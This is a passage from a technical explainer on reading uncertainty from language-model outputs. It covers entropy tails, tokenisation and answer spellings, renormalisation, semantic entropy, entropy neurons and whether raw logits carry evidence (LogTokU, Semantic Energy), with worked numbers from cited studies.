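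A more useful conversion is $e^H$, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. It equals 2 when two tokens split the probability evenly, regardless of vocabulary size.

### How 5% of the probability can supply half of the entropy

Real models never give the remaining tokens a probability of exactly zero. Suppose that two rival answers have 0.475 each and that the other 0.05 is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The entropy is

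$$H = -2\,(0.475 \ln 0.475) - 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{V-2}$$

The two rival answers contribute 0.71 nats to the entropy in either model. The tail contributes 0.69 nats with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 0.77 with 256,000, about half of the total either way. With the smaller vocabulary, $e^H$ is about 4, so the output has the same entropy as an even split among four tokens, even though only two answers are competing.

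| Measure | 50,257 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the whole vocabulary | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| The same entropy divided by $\ln V$ | 0.129 | 0.119 |
| Entropy of the top 20 tokens, rescaled to sum to one | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Entropy of the top 20 tokens plus one "other" token | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Margin between the top two tokens | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows disagree about which model is less certain, although both models treat the two rivals identically.

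The tail has so much influence because of the logarithm in the entropy formula. A small change in the probability of token $i$ changes the entropy at a rate of $-(1 + \ln p_i)$, which is largest for the least likely tokens. Moving 0.001 of the probability from one rival to the tail raises the entropy by about 0.013 nats, while moving it to the other rival lowers the entropy by about 0.000002 nats. Near a tie, entropy therefore depends much more on tokens the model will almost never choose than on which answer is ahead.

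Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, describe a problem this causes in training. Developers sometimes reward a model for high entropy so that it keeps trying different solutions. The reward has its strongest effect on the unlikely tokens in the tail, and when Hu and colleagues made it too large, the model drifted towards giving all tokens the same probability.

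They also measured the tail in Qwen2.5-7B and found that, on average, fewer than five of its 152,064 tokens had a probability above one in a million. The tail probably holds far less than 5% of the probability, because probabilities normally fall steeply from one rank to the next. The measurement doesn't strictly rule out 5%, though, since 150,000 tokens just below one in a million would add up to about 15%. A tail of 0.1%, spread evenly, would add only about 0.02 nats to the entropy.

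Further training can concentrate the probabilities even more. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it puts nearly all of its probability on one first token, yet its answers were correct about as often when it was forced to begin with a different one. The low entropy at that position mostly reflects a habit of opening replies a certain way, so it is weak evidence that the model has settled on an answer.

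### Entropy from a truncated list

One way to remove the tail is to keep the $k$ most likely tokens, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and compute the entropy. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) does something similar in training, where leaving out the unlikely tokens improved the results. In the tail example, the top-20 entropy is 0.69 nats for both vocabularies, which correctly indicates a two-way contest.

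But top-$k$ entropy can't exceed $\ln k$, or 3.0 nats for $k = 20$, however uncertain the model is. It also ignores how much probability the top $k$ tokens cover. Two leading tokens with probability 0.05 each have the same top-2 entropy as two with 0.475 each, and the same margin of zero. Yet in the first case, 90% of the probability is on other tokens. The total probability of the listed tokens should therefore be reported with the entropy or the margin.

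*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the top 50 tokens in a score for predicting wrong answers. The paper reports that the score becomes less useful when the list of tokens is too short to estimate entropy reliably.

*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) assigns the missing probability to a single extra token, "other". The paper notes that this probably underestimates the true entropy slightly. In the tail example the estimate is much too low, 0.86 nats instead of 1.40, because the missing 5% is spread across tens of thousands of tokens.

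The list itself allows a better estimate. Let $r$ be the missing probability and $p_k$ the probability of the last token on the list. No missing token can be more likely than that one, so

$$-r \ln p_k \;\le\; \text{entropy from the missing tokens} \;\le\; -r \ln\frac{r}{V-k}$$

If a top-20 list omits 5% of the probability, the twentieth token has a probability of 0.001, and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, the omitted tokens add between 0.35 and 0.69 nats to the entropy. If this range is too wide to settle a comparison, the interface has not returned enough tokens.

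### When one answer has several tokens

Truncation doesn't help if the most likely tokens include different spellings of one answer. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, " yes" (with a leading space) 0.20, "YES" 0.10 and "No" 0.40. Greedy decoding would choose "No", the most likely token, although the three forms of yes add up to 0.60. The entropy is 1.28 nats over the tokens and 0.67 over the two answers. Even if all the probability were on forms of yes, so that there was no disagreement, the token entropy could still be above 1 nat.

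Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) drew attention to this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, noting that words such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. They adjust each option's score for how likely that option is in the given type of task without the particular question. This improved multiple-choice results for all the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tested and doesn't require a list of synonyms. But the adjusted scores are no longer the model's probabilities of choosing each option, so options with equal adjusted scores may have different output probabilities.

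*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple check for whether other spellings could have changed the winner. They cannot if the probability on all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the example, comparing only "Yes" and "No" gives a gap of 0.10, with 0.30 on other strings. Other spellings could therefore change the winner, and adding them up does reverse the result.

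Adding up the spellings is the right way to find the model's answer, but it discards other information. In the Apple study of image questions, the vocabularies contained about 10 to 13 variants of yes and no. When Fedzechkina and colleagues gave a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B the logits of all the variants instead of only two, its accuracy at identifying the type of image noise rose from 0.37 to 0.72. A probe should therefore receive the logit of each spelling separately.

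A space before an answer label can change the measured accuracy. In Llama 3.1, the label "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. Some researchers end a multiple-choice prompt with "Answer:" and read the labels that include the space, while others put the space in the prompt and read the bare letters. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two conventions on 15 models and finds accuracy differences of up to 11%.

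On the MMLU benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% with bare letters and 63.9% with the space included. Its calibration error, the average gap between the probability it gave its answers and how often they were right, fell from 2.6 to 0.5 percentage points. The choice also changed the top-ranked model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. Moving the space changes the prompt as well as the tokens, so these figures reflect both a different hidden state and a different set of logits.

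### When different answers begin with the same token

Tokenisation can also hide a conflict. Suppose a model is evenly divided between "New York" and "New Orleans", which both begin with the token " New". If " New" has a probability of 0.98 and one other token has the rest, the entropy at that step is only 0.10 nats, which looks like near-certainty. At the next step, " York" and " Orleans" have 0.5 each, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. A researcher who records only the first token of the answer would miss the conflict.

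*Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026), a study of models that write network configurations, uses the highest entropy among a split word's tokens as the entropy of the word. The same rule would give 0.69 for the whole answer "New York". However, longer answers have more tokens that could have high entropy, and some of the high values will come from wording or punctuation.

If the candidate answers are known, we can instead compute the probability of each complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

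$$P(\text{New York}) = P(\text{New}) \times P(\text{York} \mid \text{New})$$

Gupta, Corona and colleagues needed this step when they asked models about coin flips in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). "Heads" was a single token, but some tokenizers split "tails" into "t" and "ails". Comparing "heads" with "t" alone would have counted every other continuation that starts with "t" as tails.

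Larger vocabularies usually contain more whole words, so different answers are less likely to share a first token, and a conflict between them may become visible there. But larger vocabularies also have room for more spellings of each word, so different spellings of the same answer may look like a conflict.

### Rescaling the probabilities of chosen answers

Researchers often keep only the probabilities of the answers they are interested in and divide by their total. For a set of answers $\Omega$, this linear renormalisation is

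$$\hat{P}(o) = \frac{P(o)}{\sum_{\omega \in \Omega} P(\omega)}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" has 0.01, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.67 and 0.33. This preserves their ratio but leaves out the 97% chance that the model would write something else, such as the start of a refusal or an explanation.

Models trained to follow instructions often begin their replies with something other than an option label. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes replies that begin "I believe the answer is", and others in which the first token "A" is an ordinary word rather than a label. *My Answer is C* (2024) finds that first-token probabilities often do not match the full text of the replies, which is a particular concern where the model is likely to refuse.

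Rescaling also has a large effect on measures of confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Rescaling over the answer labels changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. The five main models had calibration errors between 0.085 and 0.497 on the difficult MMLU-Pro benchmark, so this one choice could easily change their ranking.

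A different kind of rescaling can make a clear preference look like a tie. Gupta and colleagues contrast the linear method with earlier work that applied softmax to the probabilities themselves:

$$\hat{P}(o) = \frac{e^{P(o)}}{\sum_{\omega \in \Omega} e^{P(\omega)}}$$

Applying softmax to the probabilities 0.02 and 0.01 gives 0.5025 and 0.4975, although one answer is twice as likely as the other. As the original probabilities approach zero, every answer's share approaches $1/|\Omega|$, where $|\Omega|$ is the number of answers. Large probabilities are distorted too. If one of two answers has a probability of 1 and the other has 0, the result is 0.73 and 0.27, so no model could appear more than 73% sure when there are two answers. These distortions occur because softmax has been applied twice. Applying it once, to the logits of the chosen tokens, gives the same result as linear renormalisation.

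Using the linear method, Gupta and colleagues found that every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Applying softmax to the probabilities would have made this bias look smaller. The team checked that other continuations, such as the coin landing on its edge, were unlikely in their experiments, but acknowledged that the method would be misleading otherwise.

### Semantic entropy

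All these corrections need a list of possible answers. For open questions, where no such list exists, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning after the model has written them. They sample ten answers to each question and ask a second model whether each pair of answers implies the other in the context of the question. If the implication holds in both directions, the two answers go in the same group. The probability of a group $c$, given the question $x$, is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over groups:

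$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Because the ten samples include only some of the possible answers, Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to sum to one. When an interface returns no probabilities, they use the share of samples in each group instead, and this "discrete" version performs about as well. Suppose five samples are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and two are "France's capital Paris". The entropy over the strings is 1.03 nats, but the semantic entropy is 0. If five samples meant Paris and five meant Lyon, the semantic entropy would be 0.69 nats.

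Grouping answers by meaning solves the problem of multiple spellings, and also that of shared first tokens, because it uses complete answers. It also improved the detection of wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over the sampled strings.

Comparing meanings can go wrong, however. When one model answered a question about a launch date, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was probably none. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested the small models that many versions of the method use, which are trained to detect whether one sentence implies another. These models gave pairs of correct answers, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.",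 an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose text encoders made the opposite mistake, with an average similarity of 0.91 for contradictory answers that differed only in the key fact.

Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement that compares the fact each answer gives. Their best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare answers in their main experiments, so the score of 0.29 doesn't directly undermine their results.

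A better comparison can't help when every sample gives the same wrong answer. There is then only one group, so the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address such errors. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a score based on logits instead, reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong.

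Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, examined these errors separately. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. The low scores are partly a consequence of the definition, which selects errors that show no variation. But Tan and colleagues also counted errors in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and found that self-consistent errors were as common or slightly more common in larger models, while the other errors became much rarer.

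Sampling can also miss a competing answer that the probabilities would show. Farquhar and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the second is never sampled, so the semantic entropy is zero. Even without this restriction, ten samples would all miss it 60% of the time.

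### Comparing models with different vocabularies

To compare models fairly, we first write the answers as text, before any tokenizer divides them. For each model, we list the acceptable spellings of every answer, multiply the token probabilities within each spelling, and add the results for each answer. We avoid counting the same output twice, which would happen if the list included both "yes" and "yes, it is" as open-ended beginnings. The remaining probability goes into one "other" category. In the tail example, this gives 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.86 nats for either vocabulary. The margin between the two answers is also the same in both models, and the "other" category shows how much of the output probability the comparison leaves out.

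A strict calculation would also include the unusual ways of splitting each spelling into tokens. For example, a model can produce "tails" as one token or as several shorter ones. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argues for adding up the probabilities of all the possible splits. Gupta and colleagues assumed that each outcome had only one tokenisation, which is simpler but can leave out some of the outcome's probability.

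Dividing a whole sentence's log-probability by its number of tokens is a common mistake. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) explains that different tokenizers distribute a sentence's log-probability differently among its tokens without changing the total, so the average per token depends on the tokenizer. If two models both give a sentence a log-probability of −24, the average is −4 for a model that splits it into six tokens and −3 for one that splits it into eight. Using the total or an average per character avoids this problem.

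The standard version of semantic entropy has the same weakness, because Farquhar and colleagues average log-probabilities over tokens to avoid penalising long answers. They acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification. Their discrete version only counts samples, so it is safer for comparing models with different tokenizers. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of samples (2.3 nats for ten), regardless of vocabulary size. The number of samples, the sampling settings and the method of comparing meanings still have to be the same for every model.

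## What do the two normalisation steps hide?

The final normalisation and softmax each remove information between a transformer's last layer and its output probabilities. The final normalisation discards the hidden state's original length, and some neurons act through this step to raise or lower the entropy of the probabilities without changing the order of the answers. Softmax removes a constant shared by all the logits. Some researchers argue that this constant shows how much knowledge a model has, and that without it we can't tell a lack of knowledge from a choice between several good answers.

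### How a neuron can lower confidence without favouring any token

Each neuron in the last MLP adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. Most of these vectors raise the logits of some tokens relative to others. But GPT-2's last layer also contains neurons with unusually large output weights and very little direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these weights should have shrunk if the neurons were useless. Stolfo and colleagues worked out what these "entropy neurons" do.

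The singular values of the unembedding matrix measure how strongly it scales each independent direction in the hidden state. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the values drop sharply to almost zero at about the 755th. Moving the hidden state along any of the last dozen or so directions therefore barely changes the logits. The six entropy neurons in the study write almost exclusively along these directions.

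The neurons affect the output through the hidden state's length. Let $a$ be the length of the part that the unembedding matrix responds to, and $b$ the length of the part in the near-null directions. The final normalisation rescales the whole vector to a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, so the responsive part ends up with a length of

$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

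When an entropy neuron increases $b$, the fraction falls and all the logits shrink by the same factor. If $b$ rises from zero to about 1.7 times $a$, every logit halves. (This treats the learned scale $\gamma$ as part of the unembedding matrix. It also ignores GPT-2's learned offset, which adds a fixed amount to each logit.)

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero during training, encourages near-null directions to form. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that were identical except that one was trained with dropout. That version had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest.

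### Tests of the mechanism

To check their explanation, Stolfo and colleagues averaged out each neuron's activation, as described earlier, and measured the effect on prediction error in two ways. For the total effect, they let the final normalisation respond to the altered hidden state. For the direct effect, they kept the original divisor, so that the neuron could act only through the unembedding matrix. The share of the effect that depends on the normalisation is then

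$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons were about as large as their total effects. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and sometimes only a small fraction of it.

The normalisation accounts for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models tested. Pythia 410M also has neurons that regulate confidence differently, by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. One of them raises the entropy by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model would otherwise predict them more often than their frequency justifies. Such a neuron can change how tokens rank, so correcting for the overall size of the logits would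 not undo its effect.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing it. They replaced LayerNorm's divisor with a fixed average throughout GPT-2, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each change. Setting any of the three strongest entropy neurons to its average activation increased the prediction error in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the altered model.

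A control model had the same amount of further training but kept its LayerNorm. The three neurons had a weaker effect there than in the original model, but they still had one, so further training alone doesn't explain why the effect disappeared when the divisor was fixed. With a fixed divisor, a last-layer neuron can affect the logits only through the unembedding matrix, so the disappearance confirms that these neurons had worked through the normalisation.

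The altered GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons explains the whole change, because the other components also received more variable inputs.

### Higher entropy without a rival answer

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each written out twice. In the second copy, the model can predict most tokens from the first, so its entropy falls sharply. But one entropy neuron becomes much more active and stops the entropy from falling further. When the researchers fixed this neuron at its average activation from the first copy, the entropy dropped by up to another 70%. In natural text with a repeated six-token phrase, the drop was up to 20%.

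They then asked what activates the neuron. GPT-2 copies repeated text using induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Disabling the most important of these heads cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. In another test, they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text. This removed information about which token to copy but kept the signal that the text was repeating, and the activation stayed at about 8. So the neuron responds mainly to repetition itself, and it raises the entropy whether or not any other continuation has support.

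On ordinary text, this hedging reduces the penalty when GPT-2 is confidently wrong but makes correct predictions slightly worse. In one example, GPT-2 wrongly gave a high probability to "Mes" continuing as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron reduced the penalty for that error.

### Entropy mixes rivalry with a general confidence setting

Doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) keeps the three tokens in the same order but reduces the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 nats.

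| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.74 | 0 |

The logits (4, 4, 0) give a lower entropy than (2, 1, 0), even though the top two answers tie in the first case and one answer has a clear lead in the second. Entropy therefore depends on the scale of the logits as well as on how close the rivals are. Users can change that scale with the temperature setting, which divides every logit by a chosen number before softmax. An entropy neuron has much the same effect, except that the divisor changes from token to token.

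The logit margin also depends on the scale, unless the logits are tied. Dividing the margin by the standard deviation of all the logits cancels any factor that multiplies them all. The result still depends on how widely the logits of thousands of irrelevant tokens are spread, so it is better suited to comparing prompts within one model than to comparing models. If entropy rises on prompts meant to cause a conflict, it is worth checking whether a particular rival gained on the leading answer or all the gaps shrank together.

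Entropy neurons may also take part in real conflicts. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. It reports that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt in a range of models, and that disabling them significantly changes the text the models generate. If the models sample their tokens, a change in the scale of the logits could explain this. But a change of scale never alters which token is most likely, so a change in the text under greedy decoding would mean that the neurons also do something else.

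The final normalisation also makes it harder to measure opposition inside the model. The earlier example of two opposing components, which contributed (5, −2, 0) and (−3, 3, 0), assumed a fixed divisor. Researchers often make the same assumption when they estimate how much each component added to a logit. Baroni and colleagues checked such estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small by subtracting each head's output and normalising again. On average, the estimates were off by 49% of the size of the true effect.

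The length that the normalisation discards could be evidence of a conflict. Suppose one component pushes the hidden state 10 units towards "yes" and another pushes it 9 units back, leaving 1 unit. In a second model, both components push towards "yes", for a total of 19 units. If the hidden states contained nothing else, the normalisation would give them the same length, and the two models would have identical logits. Real hidden states contain much more, so the cancellation would normally leave "yes" with a smaller lead, but a small lead could also mean that neither component pushed very hard.

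### What softmax removes

Logits of (20, 18) and (30, 28) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A common shift like this is the only thing that softmax hides, because

$$\log p_i = \ell_i - \log Z \qquad \text{with} \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

If two sets of logits have the same probabilities, they can differ only in $\log Z$, which is one number per step.

Anyone who has the model's weights can usually recover even this number from the full log-probabilities. In the four-token model described earlier, the log-probabilities alone were enough to find the hidden state (1, 2). Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and not 102, 101, 100 and 99. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, express the link between the hidden state and the average logit as

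$$\bar{\ell} = \mu \cdot z$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average logit, $\mu$ is the average row of the unembedding matrix, and $z$ is the normalised last hidden state. In practice, the people who lose the constant are those without the weights and those who see only a short list of top tokens.

### LogTokU: treating raw logits as evidence

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that this constant matters because it contains the strength of a model's evidence. When they asked Llama 2 to name a president, its most likely choice had a probability of only 0.377, although several names would have been correct. The model gave a higher probability to its answer about the future of the universe, an unsettled question for which it had learned only one hypothesis, so probability alone makes that answer look more reliable.

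They explain the problem with an imaginary comparison. A model has met one question three times in training, with a different answer each time. It has met another question 3,000 times, with three answers in equal proportion. They say that the probabilities would be the same for both questions, but that the logits would be higher for the familiar one. If this is right, raw logits could separate ignorance from competition between well-supported answers, which entropy cannot do. (Competing answers need not conflict, of course, since two presidents' names can both be correct.)

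Their method, LogTokU, takes the $K$ largest logits at a step and treats each one, $\alpha_k$, as an amount of evidence for its token. With $\alpha_0$ as the total, it computes two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{AU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\bigl(\psi(\alpha_k+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large inputs. AU (aleatoric uncertainty) is high when the evidence is evenly divided between tokens, and EU (epistemic uncertainty) is high when there is little evidence in total. The formulas come from the Dirichlet distribution, which describes how sure we can be about a set of probabilities after a given number of observations.

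Together, the two measures define four situations, which Ma and colleagues illustrate with a medical answer by Llama 2.

| | Low EU (much evidence) | High EU (little evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| **Low AU (one leading token)** | The model is sure, as with the set phrase "has been" | The model knows little but has a suggestion, such as a drug name it has just used |
| **High AU (several tokens)** | The model knows several good continuations, as with a comma | The model doesn't know, as when it recommends chromium to diabetes patients |

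They define a token's reliability as $1/(\mathrm{AU}\cdot\mathrm{EU})$. Applying the formulas to pairs of logits that differ only by a common added constant shows how much the scores depend on that constant.

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | AU | EU | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 6.5 |
| 20, 18 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 29 |
| 30, 28 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 44 |

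For (20, 18), AU is almost at its maximum of 0.69, although one token is more than seven times as likely as the other. The AU formula depends on the ratio of the logits, whereas softmax depends on their difference. The constant therefore affects AU as well as EU, and AU is a poor guide to how close the competition is.

LogTokU nevertheless did well at detecting wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 on six Llama models, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy. The constant may not explain the gain, because LogTokU also drops most of the vocabulary and combines the remaining logits in a new way.

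A later study by some of the same researchers had more mixed results. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared LogTokU with entropy on three question sets, using two large models. LogTokU was about five points better on two sets with Llama 2 70B and nearly nine points better on one with Qwen3-32B. In the other three cases, the two methods were within a point of each other.

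Cui and colleagues also found that one model's logits can be used to find errors in another model's answers. They scored Llama 2 70B's answers to TruthfulQA with the logits of the much smaller Llama 3 3B and reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 using Llama 2 70B's own logits. Training the small model to imitate the large one raised its AUROC to 0.80. Such a score can be good for finding errors, but it may measure how plausible the text is rather than anything particular to the model that wrote it.

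### Why training leaves the constant free

The case for raw logits rests on the idea that training raises them as a model gathers evidence. But the usual training loss does not reward a higher average logit. If $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ell_i} = p_i - y_i$$

The probabilities and the $y_i$ each sum to one, so the gradients sum to zero. With logits of (2, 1, 0) and A as the correct token, the gradients are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. A step of size 1 against the gradient gives (2.33, 0.76, −0.09). A's logit rises by 0.33, the other two fall by a total of 0.33, and the average stays at 1.

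This also weakens the comparison between 3 and 3,000 training examples. More examples should raise the three answers relative to all other tokens, so the less familiar question would leave more probability on the rest of the vocabulary, and we would see this difference in the log-probabilities. If the two questions had identical probabilities for every token, the loss would not train the model to use higher logits for one than for the other.

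Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a common shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, but they argue that training still constrains the shift. They rewrite the loss as the sum of two parts. One resembles the loss in evidential deep learning, a method that trains a network to output a measure of its evidence, and the other appears to restrain the size of the logits. A common shift changes the two parts by equal and opposite amounts. If the first token is correct, moving the logits from (20, 18) to (30, 28) raises the evidential part from 0.644 to 0.660 and lowers the other part by 0.016, so the total loss stays at 0.127. The rewriting adds and subtracts the same terms, so it cannot make training favour a particular shift if the original loss does not.

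The average logit still changes during training, because training adjusts weights that many predictions share. Stollenwerk and colleagues describe one cause. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's update by a measure of how large its recent updates have been. After this division, updates that would otherwise cancel across the vocabulary no longer do, so the rows of the unembedding matrix drift together in one direction.

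Developers often limit this drift because large logits cause rounding errors. For example, if one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128, the first token's probability is 0.142. If the computer rounds 128.5 down to 128, it falls to 0.091. One remedy, z-loss, adds a small penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_z = 10^{-4}\,(\log Z)^2$$

The z-loss penalty pushes $\log Z$ towards zero. If it reached zero, raw logits would equal log-probabilities. Several recent models are trained with z-loss, so the meaning of a raw logit can vary with a training choice that has nothing to do with what the model has learned.

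Stollenwerk and colleagues propose another remedy: centring the unembedding matrix after every training step by subtracting its average row from each row. The average logit is then always zero, while the probabilities, the loss and its gradients stay the same. Interpretability researchers also centre the unembedding matrix of finished models as a standard step before analysis, as Stolfo and colleagues did. If the average logit had been 10, centring would turn logits of (20, 18) into (10, 8) and double LogTokU's EU from 0.05 to 0.10, even though the model would write exactly the same text.

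### Semantic Energy and unanimous wrong answers

Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning between sampled answers, is always zero when the samples agree. *Semantic Energy*, whose first author also led the LogTokU study, proposes using raw logits to find errors among these unanimous answers. Ma and colleagues borrow the idea of energy from physics, where states with lower energy are more stable, and define a token's energy as the negative of its logit. They average this over the tokens of each sampled answer, then sum the averages for answers with the same meaning and divide by the number of samples. Lower energy is supposed to indicate a more reliable answer.

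They tested the method on Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B with one Chinese and one English question set. Over all questions, its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, compared with between 0.70 and 0.77 for semantic entropy. When all the samples agreed, it scored between 0.59 and 0.67, while semantic entropy stayed at 0.50.

The score of 0.50 is inevitable because a measure that is zero for every question can't rank them. Semantic entropy was the only method in the comparison, so we can't tell from the results whether the average log-probability of the same tokens would have worked equally well. The results do show that the logits contain some information about which unanimous answers are wrong. An AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 is only modestly better than guessing, but sampling provides no help in these cases.

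To compare energies between questions, the method has to assume that a given logit means the same thing at every step. Ma and colleagues support this with earlier work on image classifiers and similar networks, which found much higher logits for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. But they concede that the training loss does not make logits equivalent to energy. Any resemblance, they write, comes only from constraints that initialisation and regularisation happen to impose. (They describe the loss as unaffected by the "scale" of the logits, but this is true only of adding a constant. Multiplying the logits does change the loss.)

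### A direct comparison of raw logits and log-probabilities

To find out whether the constant is useful, we need to score the same tokens with and without it. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal did this with 1,323 scientific papers in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026). For each paper, they gave a model the background and the research question, followed by one of 16 possible hypotheses, only one of which was the paper's own. They scored each hypothesis twice, by the average log-probability of its tokens and by their average raw logit. The two scores differ only by the average of $\log Z$.

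The table gives the share of papers for which the real hypothesis came first. Guessing would give 0.063.

| Model | Log-probability | Raw logit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.322 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.368 | 0.458 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.327 | 0.411 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.278 | 0.249 |
| Phi-4 | 0.327 | 0.246 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.346 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.352 | 0.135 |
| All seven | 0.331 | 0.328 |

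Raw logits did much better than log-probabilities for three models and worse for the other four. Rajwal and colleagues call the two scores roughly comparable for GPT OSS 20B, Phi-4 and Gemma 4 12B. That is fair for GPT OSS 20B, but for each of the other two models, the confidence intervals of the two scores don't overlap. All seven models ranked the real hypothesis first for 167 papers by log-probability, but for only 3 by raw logit. Gemma 2 limits the second figure, since it ranked the real hypothesis first for fewer than 180 papers by raw logit.

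$\log Z$ contained useful information about which hypothesis was real in the two Llama models and Mistral, but it was misleading in most of the others. We might expect this, because training leaves $\log Z$ largely unconstrained, so it could come to track different things in different models. Rajwal and colleagues point out that the real hypotheses may also have been better written than the alternatives, so the scores could partly reflect style.

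They suggest that Gemma 2 did badly because of logit soft-capping, which squeezes every logit into a fixed range before softmax:

$$\ell_i \leftarrow 30\tanh(\ell_i/30)$$

This is only a conjecture, but the arithmetic shows that the cap does more than shrink the raw scores. It turns (20, 18) into about (17.5, 16.1) and (30, 28) into about (22.8, 22.0), so the leading token's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.71. In Gemma 2, therefore, adding the same amount to every logit before the cap changes the output, and the same gap gives the leading token a lower probability when the logits are higher.

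### Would logits relative to their average do as well?

Logits relative to their own average are a simple alternative to raw logits and don't require the lost constant. As explained earlier, subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability gives these values.

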